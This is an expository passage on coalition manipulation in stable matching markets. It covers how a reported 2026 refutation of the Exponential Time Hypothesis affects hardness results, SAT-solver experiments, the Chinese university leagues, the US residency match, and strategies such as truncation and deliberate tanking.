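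The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes it, both with proofs in Lean. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from polynomial factors, it is 2 to a power proportional to

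n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, it is about 1.05 when n is 1,000, 0.97 when n is a million, and a half when n is around 10⁷⁷.

The real algorithm starts to help only at much larger sizes than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula on which the algorithm saves any time.

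### What the refutation changes

Gupta and Roy's proof is still correct, but it starts from a false assumption, so it no longer establishes their lower bound. This doesn't mean that a 2ᵒ⁽ᴺ⁾ algorithm for partial targets exists. The other consequences that researchers drew from the hypothesis also need a new proof, though they may still be true, as Fortnow points out in the same post.

Deng and colleagues' markets have 6n + 2m people on each side, which is also proportional to the formula's size. The hypothesis would therefore have ruled out a 2ᵒ⁽ᴺ⁾ algorithm for strict gain as well, but that conclusion no longer follows.

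A third example is *Preference Swaps for the Stable Matching Problem* (Eiben, Gutin and colleagues, 2021), which considers markets with incomplete lists, where some people may stay single. Every stable matching leaves the same people single, so a policy maker who wants fewer single people has to change the lists. Eiben and colleagues ask whether k swaps of neighbouring names are enough to make some matching of the largest possible size stable. They prove that this is NP-hard and derive a lower bound on the running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The NP-hardness theorem is still supported, but the lower bound no longer is.

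They also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, which is the usual evidence that k has to stay in the exponent of the running time. The problem resembles that of a small coalition. With complete lists there are about 2N² possible swaps, so trying every sequence of k swaps takes about (2N²)ᵏ attempts. W[1]-hardness is a statement about reductions, so it still holds without the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the hypothesis also implied that finding a clique of k vertices requires an exponent that grows in proportion to k, and this reason for taking W[1]-hardness as bad news no longer applies.

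All the NP-hardness proofs in the earlier sections, including the one for strict gain, still hold because they use only polynomial-time translations and the fact that 3-SAT, or another source problem, is NP-hard. The new running time for 3-SAT is still far from polynomial. The counting theorem holds for the same reason, although both new algorithms count satisfying assignments as well as decide whether any exist.

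### Why faster 3-SAT doesn't mean faster manipulation

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily speed up the search for a manipulation. The hardness proof translates formulas into markets, but using the algorithm to find a manipulation would require translating markets into formulas.

The manipulation problems can also be translated into 3-SAT, because they are in NP, but the translation is too large to be useful. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, two other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The rough calculation below applies the same reasoning to matching, and is not a published theorem.

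For partial targets, the obvious formula has a variable for each possible couple, which means at least N² variables, or 10,000 for N = 100. Even with the new algorithm, the exponent is then close to N², while Gupta and Roy's is only about 6N.

A more compact formula would not be enough either. Just writing down every man's partner takes about N log₂N binary digits. Even on the very optimistic assumption that the formula needs no other variables, substituting N log N for n in the new running time gives an exponent of roughly N × √(log N) × log log N, which still grows faster than N. So the refutation doesn't lead to a better algorithm for partial targets this way, though someone may find one by working on the matching problem directly.

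The exception is a market built from a formula, where one can solve the formula instead of searching the market. But nobody expects universities or hospitals to have the preferences such a market requires.

### What solvers can do

All these bounds concern the worst case. In practice, people solve large NP-complete problems every day by translating them into formulas and running a SAT solver. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which assigns trial values to some variables and derives what follows. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that excludes the combination responsible. CDCL can still take exponential time, but often it doesn't. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet an instance they can't solve unless they go looking for one. He also predicts,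 in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

The best evidence for stable matching comes from markets with couples. Doctors apply to hospital programs, and some apply as couples, who submit a joint list of pairs of programs. A stable matching may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. In *SAT is an Effective and Complete Method for Solving Stable Matching Problems*, Drummond, Perrault and Bacchus translated this problem into a formula for the SAT solver Lingeling and into an integer program (a set of linear inequalities with whole-number variables) for the commercial solver CPLEX. They generated 50 random markets of each size and allowed 90 minutes per market.

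| Single doctors | Couples | Programs | SAT solver, average time | Integer-programming solver, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 250 | 1.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 81 seconds | 114 seconds |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 16 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | Solved 16% | Solved none |
| 250 | 20 | 35 | 13 seconds | 21 minutes, solved 96% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 714 | 32 minutes | Solved none |
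| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,428 | Solved none | Not tried |

Each program takes one doctor in the first four rows and between five and nine in the last three. That change alone makes the problem much harder for both solvers. The averages leave out markets on which a solver ran out of time.

A SAT solver can also show that no solution exists, which simpler methods can't do. Drummond and colleagues compared one with a version of the Gale–Shapley algorithm adapted for couples, which takes about a second for 20,000 single doctors but sometimes misses a stable matching. When they raised the share of doctors in couples to half, in markets of 24,000 doctors and 20,000 programs, the SAT solver settled every case and found a stable matching in 56% of the markets, while the faster algorithm found no stable matchings.

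Drummond and colleagues did not test coalition manipulation, and Gupta and Roy report no experiments with their algorithm, so these times are only an indication of what a coalition could do. Strict gain could be written as a formula whose variables record who is matched with whom and which arrow leads to each woman in the suitor graph. Its clauses would require a truly stable matching, a better man for every member and a path from s to everyone.

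I would expect the formula to be large, though.

In the experiments with couples, each single doctor ranked only about ten programs, so there were about 200,000 possible pairs for 20,000 single doctors. A market with complete lists has that many pairs with about 450 people on each side.

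## What limits manipulation in real markets

If a manipulation has some downside for every member of a coalition, each member needs a better partner to come out ahead. Deng, Shen and Tang infer from their theorem on strict gain that such manipulation is unlikely, because finding a plan that gives every member a better partner takes too much computation. But the theorem shows only that finding such a plan is hard in some markets. The conclusion also depends on whether real markets resemble those, and on whether the members who gain can compensate the ones who don't.

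### Hardness as protection

The idea that difficult computations could keep people honest comes from voting theory. Every voting rule under which at least three candidates can win sometimes rewards a false ballot, unless a single voter dictates the result (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick replied in 1989 that a voter who can't work out a profitable lie will tell the truth, as Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz recount in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011).

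Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, show why one might want such a remedy. In their example, 104 voters rank three candidates L > B > U, 98 rank them B > L > U, and seven rank them U > B > L. The totals below give two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Who lies | L | B | U | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 306 | 307 | 14 | B |
| One supporter of L, who puts B last | 306 | 306 | 15 | L and B tie |
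| All 104 supporters of L | 306 | 203 | 118 | L |
| All supporters of L and all 98 supporters of B, who put L last | 208 | 203 | 216 | U |

When both camps lie, the winner is the candidate whom 202 of the 209 voters like least. Each camp's lie keeps the other's from working, much as happened with w₁ and w₂ in the four-by-four market.

The standard objection to relying on NP-hardness is that it concerns only the worst case, so a fast method might still handle nearly all elections. Mossel and Rácz make this point, and their theorem gives further reason to doubt that hardness prevents manipulation. If a voting rule is not close to one that nobody can manipulate, and ballots are random, the probability that some voter can gain by lying shrinks no faster than polynomially as the election grows, so these opportunities do not become exponentially rare.

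One reply is that worst-case hardness is still worth having, since a rule without it offers no computational protection. Some researchers have also looked for voting rules that make, say, 99% of elections hard to manipulate, but they haven't found any. Toby Walsh instead measured how hard manipulation is. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) surveys the evidence on both sides, and *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) reports experiments with two rules that are NP-hard to manipulate, one of them single transferable vote. In most of the elections he generated, a computer quickly found a manipulation or proved that there was none. The hard cases he found were closely balanced elections with highly correlated votes, and adding a single voter with unrelated preferences could make them easy.

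No one seems to have run the same kind of experiment on strict gain in stable matching, but a short calculation shows that a coalition can search a random market quickly. Suppose there are n people on each side and all the lists are complete and uniformly random. Boris Pittel proved that such a market has about (n ln n)/e stable matchings on average, and *One Strategic Woman* (Kupfer, 2026) uses the same estimate. For n = 1,000, that is about 2,500 matchings. A coalition can list them all using rotations, discard those in which some member doesn't gain, and test the rest with the suitor graph. Each test takes about n² steps, so the whole search takes a few billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds or minutes.

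So if the outcome has to be truly stable, the strict-gain problem takes polynomial time on average in these markets, however large the coalition is. By contrast, the markets that Deng and colleagues build from formulas have at least 4¹⁰⁰ truly stable matchings with just 100 variables, because the exchanges that give A₂ and B₂ their second choices in each variable gadget are independent of everything else. Real preferences aren't uniformly random either, but they tend to differ from random ones in a way that makes the search easier, since people agree more about who is desirable and that usually means fewer stable matchings.

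### If the members can share their gains

The argument from cost assumes that each member must cover her own costs. Suppose instead that members can pay each other, and that every improvement is worth the same amount to the woman who gets it.

A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each with three different variables, gives a market with 600 manipulators. The 200 women A₂ and B₂ can always gain, whatever values the variables take. A random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, or 350 clauses on average. A polynomial-time method finds an assignment that makes at least 350 true by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of true clauses. At least 350 of the 400 women R then gain too. The method works even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

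The coalition can therefore easily find a plan under which 550 of the 600 members gain and the other 50 keep their partners. If the 550 compensate the 50, everyone profits as long as taking part costs each member less than about 92% of what a better partner is worth. The hardness matters only at higher costs. At 99.9%, for example, 599 gains would not cover the costs of 600 members, and the coalition would again have to find out whether all 600 can gain.

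Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. If the four-by-four market recurs every year, w₁ can take her first choice in odd years and w₂ in even years. Each year's plan is only a weak gain, which the polynomial algorithm finds, but over two years both women do better than if they had reported honestly. Neither woman can gain by breaking that year's plan on her own, so they only have to agree on whose turn it is.

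It is unclear whether real coalitions do any of this. No source documents payments or turn-taking among the Chinese universities. The leagues couldn't enforce agreements, but that doesn't rule out weak gains, which need little commitment.

### The Chinese university leagues

Millions of students take China's national college entrance examination every year, and the number peaked at 10.5 million in 2008. Every university ranks the students by total score. Each student then submits an ordered list of about four to six universities, and the Ministry of Education runs the student-proposing Gale–Shapley algorithm.

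Some top universities could also hold their own recruitment exams. They promised extra points to students who did well, and added these to the national score if the student applied. From 2010 several leagues of universities began to hold the exams jointly, which cut costs and spared students from sitting several. The two most influential leagues formed around Tsinghua University and Peking University. Fudan and Nankai left Peking's league in 2012. In 2015 the ministry urged the leagues to dissolve because it believed they were unfair to universities outside them.

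Deng and colleagues, the source for this account, say only that it is widely conjectured that the leagues coordinated their extra points to manipulate admissions. Their algorithm shows that a league with enough information could have found a profitable plan, not that any league did. The 2012 departures don't settle the question either, because two universities might leave if a joint plan favoured other members, or if they were competing for the same students without any plan.

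Extra points are also poor evidence of lying. If all the universities in the one-to-one model truly wanted to rank students by the national score, no league could achieve even a weak gain. Gonczarowski and Friedgut's theorem shows that a plan that hurts no member hurts no other university either, so a weak gain would give at least one university a better student and none a worse one. That is impossible when the universities agree on the ranking and the same students fill the places, because one university can move up only if another moves down. A league can therefore gain only if its members' true preferences differ from the national ranking. In that case, a university that gives extra points to a gifted physicist may be reporting its preferences more accurately than if it used the national score alone.

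Deng and colleagues write that their results confirm the ministry's belief that other universities are treated unfairly. This is doubtful in their own model, because a successful plan leaves universities outside the league with students at least as good as before. Those universities fall behind only relative to the league's members, while some students end up with worse places.

### How often one college can gain

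A college admits many students, which changes what it can do by lying. Aziz, Seedig and von Wedel (2015), in *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, studied a single college that knows all the preferences and must submit a complete list. If students propose, the college can find a profitable lie in polynomial time, because whenever a profitable lie exists, some profitable lie replaces only one of its students. If colleges propose, a college with q places needs at most 2^(q−1) − 1 trial runs, which is 511 for ten places.

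They then generated markets with 100 to 200 students and 15 to 30 colleges. In some markets preferences were uniformly random, and in others they were scattered around a few reference rankings, so that participants partly agreed. For each setting they created 1,000 sets of preferences and looked for a college that could gain by lying while everyone else was honest. They counted a lie only if the college's new group of students was clearly better, student for student.

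| | Students propose | Colleges propose |
|---|---|---|
| Markets where some college can gain, average | 36.5% | 69.9% |
| Range across settings | 5.7–81.2% | 13.6–100% |
| Colleges that can gain in such a market, average | 16.6% | 9.1% |

Any particular college has roughly a 6% chance of being able to gain by lying, whichever side proposes, as estimated by multiplying the first row by the third. The first row alone makes manipulation look common and the choice of proposing side look important. It also depends on the size of the market, since it counts every market in which at least one college has a profitable lie.

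The figures for when students propose may be too low. Aziz and colleagues describe a single search procedure, which skips colleges with one place and never moves a college's least preferred admitted student. This procedure misses no successful lies when colleges propose, but when students propose, rejecting that student may be the only lie that works. Aziz and colleagues also found that lying helps considerably more often when there is a place for every student than when some students go without.

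### The US residency match

The largest test with real lists used those from the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns medical graduates to hospital programs in the United States. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson published it in 1999, using lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. They compared the algorithm then in use, in which programs proposed, with a new one in which applicants proposed. Switching algorithms affected at most 21 of more than 20,000 applicants in each year.

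To count the programs that could gain by shortening their lists, they removed each program's lowest-ranked match and everyone ranked below it. They kept the cuts only for programs that did better, and repeated this until the number of such programs stopped falling. With applicants proposing, at most 36 programs remained in any year. That maximum came in 1995, and a further check lowered the limit for that year to 22. Kojima and Pathak (2009) summarize the results in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, reporting that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 to 4,000 programs could have gained by shortening their lists or understating how many places they had.

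These figures are calculated on the assumption that the submitted lists were honest. If the programs had already manipulated their lists, opportunities that existed beforehand might not appear in the data. Roth and Peranson therefore also simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. With more than 10,000 applicants who each listed 15 programs at random, fewer than 0.1% would have got a different place if the other side had proposed. With complete lists, the share was over 90% even with only 1,000 applicants.

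When few applicants can get different places in different stable matchings, a coalition has little to search through. Suppose there are 20 such applicants, and ignore couples and other complications of the real match. If the 20 form ten pairs who can each swap places independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable matchings, and a coalition could test them all. If all 20 can only move together in a single cycle, there are just two. Computational hardness can't be what protects a market like this one, where most programs have nothing to gain from lying.

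### Large markets with short lists

Short preference lists are the main limit on manipulation in real markets. In *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, Immorlica and Mahdian (2003) considered one-to-one markets in which everyone on one side lists a fixed number of partners, drawn at random from any distribution. As the market grows, the share of people with more than one stable partner tends to zero. A person with only one stable partner can't gain by lying on their own.

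Kojima and Pathak extended this to colleges with several places. A college can then sometimes gain even if it gets the same students in every stable matching, so the earlier theorem isn't enough. They assumed that

- each student lists k colleges, and k stays fixed as the market grows
- no college has more than a fixed number of places
- the number of students grows no faster than in proportion to the number of colleges
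- every college prefers any student to an empty place.

The expected share of colleges that can gain then tends to zero, whether they misreport their lists, their number of places or both.

The proof follows what happens after a college strategically rejects a student. The student applies to the next college on their list, which may reject someone else, who then applies elsewhere. The first college benefits from the lie only if this chain leads a better student to apply to it. In a large market with short lists, many colleges have empty places, and the chain nearly always ends at one of them first.

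Very popular colleges can be exceptions. In an example from Kojima and Pathak, two colleges, c₁ and c₂, each attract a third of all first choices, however many colleges there are. Student s₁ lists c₁ first and c₂ second, and s₂ does the opposite, but each college prefers the student who ranks it second. If c₁ lists only s₂, it rejects s₁, who then applies to c₂. That college accepts s₁ and rejects s₂, who goes to c₁. These two students have such lists with probability 1/36, which doesn't shrink as the market grows. The example refutes a claim by Immorlica and Mahdian that honesty is always close to an equilibrium in large markets of this kind. Kojima and Pathak proved that honesty is close to an equilibrium if the market also has enough fairly popular colleges with places to spare. Under further conditions, they extended this result to coalitions.

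Students in the Chinese leagues listed only four to six universities, which suggests that a typical university seldom gained by lying. But the leagues consisted of top universities, which are the most likely exceptions.

### One woman in a balanced market

With complete lists and equal numbers on the two sides, a single lie can change almost the entire outcome. Kupfer studied a market of n men and n women with uniformly random lists. One woman knows everyone's preferences and may leave men off her list, while everyone else reports honestly. The figures below are leading terms, so they are approximate at n = 10,000.

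| Expected average rank of partner | All honest | One woman lies as well as she can |
|---|---|---|
| Women | n/ln n, about 1,086 | (ln n)², about 85 |
| Men | ln n, about 9 | n/(2 ln n), about 543 |

Kupfer had earlier shown that the women's average is at most a constant times (ln n)⁴. At this size, (ln n)⁴ is about 7,200, which is worse than the average under honest reports, so the new result is much more informative.

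To see how one woman can have so much influence, suppose she rejected every man. Some man would always be without a partner, and he or someone he displaced would keep proposing until one man had proposed to every woman. That would take roughly n²/ln n proposals instead of n ln n, and about n/ln n men would have proposed to her, or about 1,086 when n = 10,000.

Her best lie is to wait for her favourite among these men and accept him when he proposes. He is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of proposals. If he is the jth to propose to her, the men's average rank is about j when the run stops, and the women's is about n/j. If he comes halfway through, as number 543, the women's average is about 18, which is also the median. If he is among the first eleven, the women's average stays above 900. These rare early arrivals raise the mean to 85.

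The effect depends on there being equal numbers of men and women. A woman who rejects everyone for a while in effect leaves n men competing for n − 1 women. If there is already one more woman than men, her holding out only makes the numbers equal. In *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) showed that an imbalance of even one person leaves nearly everyone with a single stable partner and strongly favours the smaller side. In a 2013 draft, Ashlagi and colleagues proved that with n men and n + 1 women, the men's average rank is very likely to be at most 3 ln n in every stable matching, or about 28 at n = 10,000.

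The influence of Kupfer's woman also depends on her being able to leave men off her list. If she must submit a complete list, she always holds someone after her first proposal, and the run ends as soon as every woman has received a proposal. Since the men's lists are random, this takes about n ln n proposals, and her choice of which man to hold can't extend it by more than a small factor. The average rank of the men's partners then stays around ln n, and that of the women's partners around n/ln n. A university that could only add points would therefore have far less influence than Kupfer's woman.

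The assumptions explain why these studies seem to disagree:

| Study | Lists | Numbers on the two sides | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Complete | More students than colleges, several places each | A college can gain in 37% of markets if students propose |
| Kojima and Pathak | Short on the students' side | Students at most proportional to colleges | The share of colleges that can gain tends to zero |
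| Ashlagi and colleagues | Complete | Unequal | Nearly everyone has one stable partner |
| Kupfer | Complete, but the liar may shorten hers | Equal | One lie transforms the market |

Residency matching and school choice are closest to the second row. In New York, for example, about three quarters of students listed fewer than 12 of roughly 500 school programs.

### What a liar has to know

In all these results, the liar has full information. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, asked how much information she needs if she refuses to take risks. They call a lie safe if it never leaves her worse off than honesty would, no matter what reports come from the people she knows nothing about.

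Under the Gale–Shapley algorithm, any lie that could help someone who knows nothing about the others' preferences could also hurt them. A woman who rejects one man for another she likes less may never get a better proposal. But Hartman and colleagues proved that knowing three other people's lists can be enough for her to lie safely and benefit if she may shorten her own list, and knowing five can be enough if she may only reorder it. They conjectured that neither number can be lower.

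The first market in this report shows that knowing three people's lists can be enough for reordering too. In it, w₁ ranks m₂, m₁, m₃ and reports m₂, m₃, m₁. Suppose she knows only the lists of m₁, m₂ and w₂, and the market may contain any number of other people. If m₃ never proposes to her, her lie makes no difference. If he does, she rejects m₁, who proposes to w₂. He is w₂'s first choice, so w₂ keeps him and rejects m₂. Then m₂ proposes to w₁, so she gets her favourite whatever the other people report.

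She still has to know the right three lists, and they have to fit together in this way. A coalition usually needs to know much more, because the suitor graph is built from every man's list and every honest woman's list. The Chinese universities apparently knew less than that, since they promised extra points before students submitted their lists. They may have had good guesses about where students would apply, but the theorem on strict gain assumes they knew the lists. A coalition willing to take risks could act on such guesses, but some of its plans would fail.

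### Strategies outside the theorem

Colleges can also misreport how many places they have. In an example from Kojima and Pathak, a college with three places gets its second, third and fourth choices if it reports honestly. If it declares only one place, the students it turns away displace its first choice from another college, and it gets only that student. This benefits the college only if it values that student more than the other three together. Kojima and Pathak also quote a New York school official describing this practice under the city's earlier system, which was not stable. A school expecting 100 new pupils might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 outside the official process.

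A subtler option is to change how others rank you. Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, considers participants who deliberately make a bad impression on partners they don't want. In his simplest example, student s₁ prefers school A to B, s₂ prefers B to A, and each school prefers the student who ranks it second. If everyone is honest, each school receives one proposal, so neither could gain by reordering its list. But if A puts s₁ off enough that s₁ now prefers B, both students apply to B. B keeps s₁, and A gets its favourite, s₂, while reporting its preferences truthfully.

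Bailey proved that a woman can achieve everything truncation does by moving down men's lists. Suppose she picks one of her stable partners and moves to the bottom of the list of every man she likes less than him. The stable matchings that remain are exactly those that would remain if she had cut her own list below that partner. Several women can do this at once, and each then gets her best stable partner.

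An office that requires complete lists therefore doesn't necessarily confine a coalition to the hard problem. In the ten-by-ten market built from the unsatisfiable formula (x) ∧ (¬x), the four manipulators cannot all gain by reordering their lists. But if each could deter every man except her favourite, all four would get their first choices. They could work out whom to deter by running the women-proposing algorithm once.

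This kind of manipulation is harder to carry out than to compute, because a participant has to control what others think of them and still has to know the preferences on both sides. US residency programs could attempt it through interviews, since many applicants say that the interview day influenced their rankings. But Bailey cites no evidence that any program has deliberately put applicants off, and treats whether this happens as an open empirical question.
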